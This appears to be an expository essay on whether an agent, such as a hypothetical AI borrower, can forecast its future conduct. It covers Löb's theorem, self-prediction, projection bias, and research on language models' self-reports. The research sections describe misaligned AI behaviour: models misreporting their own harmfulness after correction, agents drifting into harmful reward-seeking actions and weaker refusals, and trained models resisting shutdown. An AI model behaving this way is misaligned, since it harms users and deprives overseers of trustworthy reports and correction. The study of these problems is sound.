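5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.
6. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical mistake. $P$ is true, but only because the agent never takes the ten. Thinking for longer won't help, and the agent never learns from experience what the ten is worth.

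This example works partly because the program treats the two bills differently. An agent that looks for the shortest proof and takes whichever bill it supports taking will take the ten in this simple world. But the agent can still choose wrongly in a world that is harder to analyse, because the misleading proof may be shorter than the sensible one.

One proposed repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one action must take a different one. The designers deliberately give the agent the behaviour of the contrary program. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can never prove in advance which bill it will take, because finding the proof would make the conclusion false. It therefore can't prove that it won't take the ten and then infer that the ten is worthless.

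In the online discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will eventually prove that taking the five pays $5 and taking the ten pays $10. But the rule works only if the agent notices the simple consequences of what it has proved. An agent might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take the five", in which case the rule would not apply and the agent could still take the five.

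Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what each option is worth. *Embedded Agency* objects that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a regular one. For example, an interviewer hiring a security guard who is an excellent judge of character might not foresee a single random theft, but would refuse to hire someone who steals as a matter of policy. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would underestimate how much a policy of stealing would hurt its chances of being hired.

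People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows they will take it might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but this odd thought is harmless because the ten really is better. This kind of thought becomes harmful when it leads someone to choose the worse option. Suppose the borrower is sure it will keep the computers, and believes it would return them only if something had gone wrong with its mind. It might then treat damage to its mind as a consequence of returning them, and keep them to avoid it.

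### Betting on your own decision

Being certain of your choice also causes trouble in probability theory. To evaluate an act $A$, you might ask how likely an outcome $B$ is if you do $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

If you are certain that you won't do $A$, this is zero divided by zero. Many philosophers and decision theorists hold that you can't be certain whether you will take an option while you are still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and argued that you can't assign any probability to taking it, not even 70%, a view Levi expressed as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

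Spohn's main argument is about bets. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. To have a probability for an event is to have a betting rate for it. If $90 is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays $200 if the event happens, your probability is 90/200, or 0.45.
2. Suppose you buy a bet on your own act $A$, with price $C$ and payout $S$. Doing $A$ is now worth an extra $G = S - C$ to you.
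3. You are certain that you will do whatever is worth most to you.
4. You should therefore buy the bet if $A$ plus the gain $G$ is worth more to you than the alternative $B$, and refuse it if it is worth less.
5. Your decision depends on the gain $G$ and not on the rate $C/S$. You therefore have no betting rate for $A$, and no probability for it either.

Suppose an evening at home is worth $10 to you and an evening at the cinema is worth $4. A friend offers you a $1 bet that pays $2 if you go to the cinema. The $1 profit would make the cinema worth only $5, so you refuse and stay at home. If the friend instead offers a $90 bet that pays $100, the $10 profit would make the cinema worth $14, so you buy the bet and go. You have refused a bet at a rate of 0.5 and accepted one at 0.9, so your bets can't measure how likely you think you are to go.

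Rabinowicz points out that Spohn never states the third premise. It is strange in an argument against self-prediction, because anyone who knows which option is best and is certain they will choose the best option has already predicted what they will do. Rabinowicz also questions the first premise, since a person's probabilities usually show up in their bets but perhaps don't have to.

The philosopher James Joyce objects that the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Your friend's $90 bet gave you a reason to go to the cinema, so your willingness to buy it doesn't show how likely you were to go before the offer. Joyce also thinks that while you are deliberating, your beliefs about what you will do needn't follow the earlier evidence, because your decision can make those beliefs true.

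In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek draws out some odd consequences of Spohn and Levi's view. While you are choosing between red and white wine, you surely think you are more likely to order either than a shot of petrol, but their view rules this out. If you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry only if you choose Iraq, their view implies that you can't have any opinion about how likely she is to worry. Or suppose you read a file about someone facing a decision, put the chance that they will accept an offer at 80%, and then discover that the file is about you. It would be strange if you then had to abandon the estimate.

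Levi defended the view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks the best argument for it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of the disagreement is about words. If having a probability just means being disposed to bet in a certain way, Levi is right, but a small extension of that definition makes him wrong. The replies to the betting argument seem convincing, since that argument shows at most that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of probability.

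Spohn and Levi make the better point that the probability you assign to your own choice doesn't help you make it. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and judge that you will probably stay in bed. This gives you no reason to stay in bed or to get up, because you can make the forecast false by getting up. The forecast could still be useful to somebody deciding whether to make you breakfast.

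Their argument also covers only the choice you are making now. Levi allows you to assign probabilities to choices you will make later, so the borrower can estimate its chances of returning the computers in ten years. But if the lender's question prompts the borrower to decide now, its "I would" may express that decision rather than an estimate.

### Whether you will and whether to

The lender can find out whether the borrower has made a prediction or a decision by asking for its reasons. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses the example of a sports match. You might predict that you will lose because your opponent is better, or decide to lose because you think you would gain something by it. Either way you expect to lose. Your opponent's skill is evidence about *whether you will* lose, which is a question you could ask about anyone. The gain is a reason bearing on *whether to*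 lose, which you can settle only for yourself.

The same test applies to the borrower. Its statement "I have returned every loan so far" is evidence, which the lender can check. If it says instead, "The computers are yours, and keeping them would be wrong", it is giving a reason to return them. The lender can learn from this what the borrower now intends, but the reason supports a forecast only if the borrower will still find it convincing in ten years.

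Hieronymi disagrees with philosophers who, following Kant, think that we predict and decide from two separate points of view and have to set our predictions aside while deciding. Suppose your therapist, who knows you well, predicts that you will adopt a child. You trust the therapist and are confident that you will, but you haven't decided, because you haven't yet seen enough reason to do it. As you come to see the reasons, your confidence in the prediction need not get in the way of deciding, and it may even grow.

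Whether an outcome is certain and whether it depends on you are separate questions. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of yours can affect, the outcome is uncertain even though it isn't up to you. The adoption can be certain and still depend entirely on your deciding to go ahead.

### The hurtful phone call

Your prediction and your decision differ when you expect to do something you think you shouldn't. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines you wondering whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day. The best thing would be to call her and be kind. But your calls usually go badly, and you have good reason to expect that you would say something cruel. An email would disappoint her, but a cruel call would hurt her more. The question is whether you should call, given that nothing would prevent you from being kind on the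 phone.

Sending the email seems prudent but also evasive. White compares this to the case of a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the races. The friend agrees that home repairs would be a better use for it, but insists he is only making a prediction. The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion". In his view, someone who uses evidence to answer a question that is theirs to decide treats their own conduct as if it were outside their control.

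White replies that you can expect to be cruel and still accept full responsibility for what you say. You doubt that you will stick to a decision made before the call once you are talking. That unreliability is a fault in you, but ignoring it would only make things worse for your mother.

But White doesn't think predicting that you will behave badly justifies doing whatever would then be second best. A friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre knows he is bad at keeping secrets and will probably let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, while it will get a laugh. If we consider only the expected results, Pierre's reasoning looks as good as yours about the email.

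White explains the difference by comparing the reasons for each choice. You choose the email to spare your mother's feelings, and that is also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre chooses to tell the secret now to get a laugh, but the laugh is a reason against keeping the secret, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it. White concludes that a predicted failure can justify a second-best option only on grounds that don't compete with doing the best thing, because otherwise people could profit from their own faults. Hieronymi agrees that Pierre does wrong, but places the fault in the reasons he acts on rather than in his attitude to his weakness.

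White's rule may not be enough. Patty is trying to give up smoking, but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save about $10. Saving money doesn't compete with giving up smoking, so the rule allows her to keep the pack, even though having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. White is unsure whether this calls for a second rule.

A borrower that expects to be tempted could protect the lender's claim to the computers by asking for a smaller loan or suggesting that the lender keep a way to switch them off. But if the borrower reasons that it will eventually break the agreement and may as well sell a few computers now, it is making the same excuse as Pierre.

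### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which people were much more likely to agree to a request after predicting whether they would. A caller asked residents of an American town whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. A few days later, somebody phoned with the real request, and 31% agreed. Among similar people who had not made a prediction, only 4% agreed.

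These predictions were 44 percentage points too high as forecasts of what people would have done if nobody had asked them to predict. They were only 17 points too high as forecasts of what the same people then did, because making the prediction had moved their behavior closer to it.

About 27 of every 31 volunteers would probably have refused if they hadn't first made a prediction. So when someone predicted they would volunteer and later did, their correct prediction was poor evidence that they had known something about themselves. They may have been more like the compliant agent, which does whatever it is predicted to do.

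The lender may not care why the computers come back. In the earlier invented example, 665 of the 905 borrowers who said "I would" were keepers, or 73%. If saying it turned a quarter of the 240 breakers among them into keepers, the figure would rise to 725 out of 905, or 80%, even though the answer was no better a guide to who was a keeper when the borrowers gave it. But this improvement depends on the borrower remembering its answer and still wanting to live up to it for ten years, whereas Sherman's volunteers had to do so for only a few days.

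## Predicting a self that will have changed

Sherman's volunteers had changed little between making their forecasts and getting the second call. The borrower has to forecast ten years ahead, and it can run only the decision-making it has now. Let $D_0$ be the borrower's decision system today and $D_t$ the one it will have when the loan ends. In the real situation $s$ it will do $D_t(s)$, but self-simulation today can at best produce $D_0(s)$.

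If the simulation theory is right, an agent can partly correct for the influence of its present values on the forecast, because desires are among the inputs to its decision system. A borrower that expects to care more about its own research in ten years can add that desire to the pretence. But it has to know which desires to add, and its present decision system will still weigh them against honesty as it does today. If that weighing is going to change, no pretend input will reproduce the future decision.

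### Choosing next week's snack

Economists have a name for a milder version of this error. In 2003 George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin defined *projection bias* as the tendency to expect future tastes to be closer to present ones than they will be. Let $u(x, q)$ be how much a person values $x$ when in state $q$. Someone now in state $q_0$ who tries to predict how much they will value $x$ in a later state $q_t$ arrives at

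$$\tilde{u}(x, q_t \mid q_0) = (1 - \alpha)\,u(x, q_t) + \alpha\,u(x, q_0).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the prediction is correct. If $\alpha$ is 1, the person treats the later self as identical to the present one, which Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant forecast. Loewenstein and his co-authors think people usually fall in between, so they get the direction of a change right but underestimate its size.

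One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran on office workers in Amsterdam. The workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. Some were hungry when they chose and others had just eaten. The table gives the share who picked something unhealthy:

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
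|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People made some allowance for how they would feel in a week, but their present hunger also affected the choice. We can apply the formula loosely to the percentages themselves, taking 78% and 26% as what people choose when their hunger will not change. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.42 for the full workers who would be hungry in a week and about 0.31 for the hungry workers who would be full.

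This prediction should have been easy, because all the workers had been hungry and full many times, often on the same day, and could remember both. The borrower has no experience of being its successor. Hunger also comes and goes, whereas a change in the borrower's values may be permanent, in which case its old promise will never look right to it again.

### The end of history illusion

People seem to make a similar mistake about their characters. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and asked others how much these would change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 with the change 40-year-olds remembered since age 30.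 At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. The psychologists called this the "end of history illusion", because people appeared to think they had just become the person they would remain.

The illusion also affected what people would pay. Participants offered $129 on average to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week.

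The main comparison has a measurement problem. The researchers had people rate themselves on personality scales as they were now and as they would be, then took the size of the difference and ignored its direction. Suppose you think you are equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Your best single forecast is your present score, so the researchers record an expected change of zero. But if everyone makes this forecast and then moves by one point, the average change is one point. People who understood perfectly how changeable they were would still appear to suffer from the illusion. In general, for a change $X$,

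$$|E[X]| \le E[|X|].$$

Quoidbach and his co-authors dealt with this by asking another group simply how much they had changed or would change, without having to name a direction. The gap remained. The ticket prices are also hard to explain away like this, because not knowing which band you will like in ten years is a reason to offer less for your present favourite. (People may have allowed for rising ticket prices, though.)

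People may instead have predicted accurately but exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. To check, the researchers used an American survey that measured the same adults' personalities about ten years apart. Those adults had changed about as much as the participants remembered changing. This supports the claim that the illusion is real for personality, but the survey offered no such check on values, and the borrower's values matter most to the lender.

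### Experiences that change what you want

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that you can't know what some experiences are like until you have had them. A trivial example is tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time. Other experiences change what you care about most. Having a first child may be both kinds of experience. On the usual theory of rational choice, you should work out how good each option's possible outcomes would be for you, weight them by their probability, and pick the option with the highest total. Paul objects that prospective parents try to do the first step by imagining life with a child, but this can't work because they don't know what it will be like and their preferences will have changed by the time they judge the result.

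Several philosophers replied that you don't have to imagine it. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that people can rely on the testimony of parents. Surveys also measure how satisfied parents are. Psychological evidence suggests that relying on other people's reports often works better than imagining the experience yourself. In 2009, Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Those who saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him predicted more accurately than those who saw his photograph and profile, although most participants believed the profile would be more useful.

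Paul has two answers to the reply. An average over parents may not apply to you, since you don't know which parents you resemble in the relevant way. And a person who makes the biggest decisions of their life by consulting statistics is no longer deciding from their own point of view, which she thinks is a serious loss.

The second answer matters a great deal to someone deciding how to live, but not to the lender, who only wants an accurate forecast. The borrower, too, only needs to know what its successor will do, not what it will be like to be that successor. The record of earlier borrowers that had grown in the same way would be better evidence of that conduct than anything the borrower could imagine. Paul's first answer is harder to dismiss, because no such record exists if this borrower is the first to become so capable.

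### Models that describe what they have become

Researchers can deliberately change a language model and then ask the changed model about itself. They usually make the change by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were ordinary answers, such as the next country in a list, and the examples included no questions about what the model *would* answer. The fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts too. When they asked it to predict its answers to prompts where its behaviour had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

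We should expect this if a model predicts its answer by starting to compute it. The same weights produce the answer and the prediction, so changing them changes both. A model that had memorised facts about itself during the earlier training would have kept describing its old behaviour. The 21.7% may mean that GPT-4o did this to some extent, though some of those matches must be luck, since properties such as "odd or even" have few possible values.

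Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested something closer to a tendency in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour, and found that the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in the same three settings, training one model to choose risky gambles over safe rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

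The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, and the coding model did so in 82% of its answers. The third model was right 72% of the time when the secret word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". Bozoukov and colleagues made a far smaller change, to a single layer of the network, and got similar figures for risk-taking and coding and somewhat lower ones for the secret words. They also produced the self-descriptions without fine-tuning the weights, by adding one fixed pattern to the network's activity.

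That last result suggests a less impressive explanation. If a single push towards risk makes a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, the answer may be another effect of the push rather than something the model found out about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the patterns for risk-taking and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the models weren't using a general ability to inspect themselves. The researchers suggest that each model may have adopted a separate "self-aware persona" for its topic. The lender could use such a report whatever its origin, as long as the report kept matching the conduct.

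It doesn't always. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, changed three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then tried to change them back. They began by fine-tuning the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on the correct answers. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were, and asked the models whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. All scores run from 0 to 1:

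| Stage (average of three models) | Harmfulness of replies | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After the correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Before any of this training, the models scored close to zero on both harmful replies and self-assessed harmfulness. Across 15 models, including some that Vaugrante and colleagues had trained on insecure code, the two measures had a correlation of 0.79, so the models' reports broadly followed their conduct as it got worse and then better. But training on correct answers undid less than half of the rise in harmful replies, and about four-fifths of the rise in self-assessed harmfulness. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which called themselves harmless again while still giving harmful replies. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, which probably makes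 the conduct look worse than it usually was. Even so, the reports were least reliable just after an attempt to correct the model, which is when people would be most likely to ask for reassurance.

In all these experiments the models described a policy they already had. A new parent can tell you what they care about now, but a year earlier they may have had no idea they would come to care about it. Likewise, the borrower's successor may know whether it will return the computers, but the lender has to decide whether to lend them before the successor exists. Asking again every year would help only while the lender could still take the computers back.

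### Training a model on its own record

If models are so poor at describing their own tendencies, one remedy is to measure the tendencies and train the models to report them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They chose the tendency to answer "yes", which also worries survey researchers, because it differs from model to model and so general knowledge about AI would not help a model predict its own. For example, a model may endorse a behaviour 80% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", but only 60% of the time when it means answering "no". The 20-point gap measures the tendency. Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's answers on many topics, trained it to state the rates, and tested it on 40 topics excluded from the training.

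The training worked, but it also altered how the models answered the questions. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured gaps:

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
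| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Let $b$ be a record of a model's behaviour and $g(b)$ its behaviour after training on that record. The record is still true after training only if $g(b) = b$. A prediction must meet the same condition when the agent hears it and may react. Gemma came close to meeting this condition after one round because its behaviour barely changed. One could repeatedly measure a model and train it on the new record, but its behaviour isn't guaranteed to settle.

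They say that Llama, which changed the most, partly described the model it used to be. Qwen seems a clearer example, because its predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, whereas Llama's fitted its new behaviour much better than its old.

Some of the improvement on other tests came from training making models more alike, rather than from self-knowledge. On the evaluation of how models treat different applicants, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But a forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more like the other models and therefore easier to predict. For Gemma, the two figures were 0.41 and 0.12, so this effect explains a smaller share of its gain.

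### Agents that change through their own work

Blandfort and Pawar chose what to train their models on, but the borrower will learn from whatever it happens to do over ten years. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that likewise improve themselves by retraining on tasks they invent, keeping notes on past work, writing their own tools, or reorganising how they divide up a job.

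One coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down the strategies that had worked. When it could use these notes, the share of requests to write harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had altered the model's weights or given it malicious examples.

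In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a history of earlier cases with the feedback each had received. A service agent that had earned good ratings for refunds began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. A medical agent that had earned good feedback for being reassuring told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of these cases. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves to control their content, so the figure doesn't measure how often such habits develop in normal use. They saw similar results when they let histories build up through simulated conversations.

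Retraining caused drift too. One model's safety score fell gradually over 200 steps of training on coding problems it had set for itself, and a supervisor could not have picked out any single step as the mistake. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped avoiding phishing websites and began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

Shao and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict any of this. But suppose the coding agent had tested itself thoroughly on the first day and reported that it would refuse nearly every harmful request. The report would have been correct at the time, but wrong almost half the time as a forecast of the agent's conduct after three rounds of bug-fixing.

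The coding agent's case is more hopeful in one respect. Its successor was the same network plus some notes, so anyone with the notes could have created the successor early, by giving them to a copy, and watched what it did. A borrower that changes mainly by adding to its memory could offer the lender this test before adopting each new batch of notes. This would be a real improvement on imagining what the successor would do, because the copy's decision system is $D_t$, not $D_0$. But the test can only cover notes that already exist.

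### Forecasting what training will do

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models can predict how training will change them. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception, increased more than harmless training would explain. Forecasters then estimated the probability of each outcome from 100 of the training examples, a definition of the fault with some test questions, and a description of the model. In one version of the task, the forecaster was the model to be trained.

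They scored the forecasts partly by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the fault increased than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself | below 0.5 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A model that Chen and colleagues trained to forecast | 0.68 |
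| A statistical formula using an AI's reading of the data | 0.80 |

The models could not usefully predict their own future behaviour. This does not show that outsiders predict better simply because they are outsiders. Several of the leading models also did little better than guess, and they were generally more capable than the models forecasting their own training. A fairer comparison would give the same prompt to each model and an equally capable outsider. The models were also predicting scores on multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues treat as a stand-in for misbehaviour in real conversations.

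The successful formula used very little information about the particular model. An AI auditor searched all the training data and rated how deliberately it pushed towards the fault in question, and how strongly it pushed towards any fault at all. The formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had increased in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The rating for pushing towards any fault contributed most to the prediction, while the model's existing tendency added only a weak signal. If the outcome depends mostly on the data, even perfect self-knowledge would have done little to help a model predict it.

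Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, also found that the effects of training depend mainly on the data. They ran an automated search for data that looks ordinary but changes a model in ways a reader wouldn't expect. One of the 6,575 datasets they found contains everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used one small model, but 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five other models they tried. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess.

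Experts were poor at predicting the effects of training on such data. When 21 machine-learning researchers chose from eight possible effects, they picked one that the data had in 63% of cases, against 50% for random guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%. Part of its lead came from often answering that a model would resist being shut down, which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. On the stricter test of naming the effect that the search had aimed for, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 57%, with chance at 12.5%. The search favoured data that would fool a reader, so the effects of ordinary training are probably easier to predict.

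A third method comes closest to having a model imagine its own future. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran a model over the training data without letting it learn anything, and averaged the activity this produced. They then added that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. In effect, the present network answered under the influence of the data, as a rough copy of what it would become. They tried this with data that looked harmless but shifted a model's favourites:

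| Qwen3-14B names as its favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were good, though Wang and colleagues picked the strength of the added pattern that gave the best result, which requires knowing the outcome. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but missed most of the change, as people do when they project their present tastes onto the future. For New York, it predicted a small rise in the preference, which instead almost vanished.

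The lender could use these methods on the borrower's next round of training if it could see the data first. It could also train a cheaper model on the same data and observe the result. Neither approach would cover the full ten years of the loan, because nobody can list today what the borrower will read, attempt and conclude in that time, and much of it will depend on choices made by successors that don't exist yet.

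## What an agent can prove about its successor

If the borrower can show that its successors will return the computers whatever they read and decide, nobody needs to predict those details. Engineers often reason like this. The example in Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe its moves would tend towards winning.

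Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a more capable agent, especially one's own successor. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know all the successor's choices, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. This is slightly too strong, since a successor could make the same choices a thousand times faster. But in either case, the borrower can't work through ten years of its successors' choices.

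The agent therefore has to stop predicting particular acts and look for a property that all of them will share. It no longer tries to show that its successor will do $a$ and that $a$ is safe. It tries to prove

$$\forall a\,(\text{the successor does } a \rightarrow a \text{ is safe}),$$

which doesn't mention any particular act. The agenda compares a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general would be far harder to verify, because running a war means inventing strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

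### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

If the borrower acts only on proofs, it cannot use the argument that its own reasoning is sound, its successor reasons the same way, and so its successor's reasoning is sound too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed this for such agents in 2013. The reason is Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the five-dollar bill.

Let $T$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ when $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement, inside the system, that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is

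$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

A system $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ ("if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true") only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway. A consistent $T$ therefore cannot prove this for every statement, even though doing so would only amount to trusting its own proofs. For example, if $\varphi$ is 0 = 1, then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

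Now suppose the borrower acts only after proving in $T$ that the act is safe. It is considering a successor that would follow the same rule but find proofs much faster.

1. The borrower may create the successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't list the successor's acts, so it reads the successor's code. From this it proves that the successor will do $a$ only if $T$ proves that $a$ is safe.
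3. To conclude that $a$ really is safe, it needs the further step "if $T$ proves that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe", for every act the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for all acts only if it can already prove that all acts are safe.
5. If all acts were safe, nobody would need the rule. If some are not, the borrower has to refuse the upgrade, although the successor would follow exactly the rule that the borrower follows itself.

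An outsider who believes that the theorems of $T$ are true can easily approve the successor. The agent relies on the same belief whenever it acts on a proof, but it can't prove the belief within $T$, so it can't approve even obviously harmless rewrites of itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the Löbian obstacle.

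People disagree about how much this matters. MIRI's *New report* (2015) grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Critics add that programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method works for every program. Fallenstein and Soares reply that an agent might still want proofs when it needs very high confidence in a later version's code. They also expect similar problems for agents that don't use formal logic.

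### Putting things off for ever

An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice tomorrow with the same code. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

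Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The agent's mistake is to trust its successor's reasoning completely, which it could do with or without formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, but it had almost the same fault. Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, so it avoids the mistake and presses the button today.

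A loan without a return date would create the same problem, because the borrower could keep the computers forever while sincerely trusting each successor to return them.

### Weaker systems and narrower claims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed giving each successor a slightly weaker system, one that can prove less than its predecessor's. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't approve another successor. An agent that expected a hundred revisions could start at $T_{100}$, but it would have to choose the limit in advance.

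Benja Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements, where each system can prove that certain theorems of the next are true. The agent can then rewrite itself any number of times. The guarantee covers only theorems of the form "for every time $\ell$, $\psi$ holds at $\ell$", where a computer could check $\psi$ at any given time. For example, $\psi$ could be "the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$".

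If a statement like this is false, someone could discover that at a definite time. The lender can check "The borrower will have returned the computers by the end of year ten" when that year ends, but no amount of waiting would disprove "The borrower will eventually return the computers." So there is a logical reason to put a date on the loan, as well as the commercial one.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the obstacle affects more than self-improvement. Suppose a machine may act once it has verified a statement $A$, and it builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in that system, but it still has to check the proof line by line before it may act. The same obstacle can arise without an assistant.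 The machine might prove that a proof of $A$ exists, yet be unable to act because that proof is too long for anyone to write out.

Designers could fix both cases by letting the machine act on a proof that $A$ is provable, but other cases would remain. The machine might prove "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that each of infinitely many cases is provable, but be unable to prove the general statement it needs.

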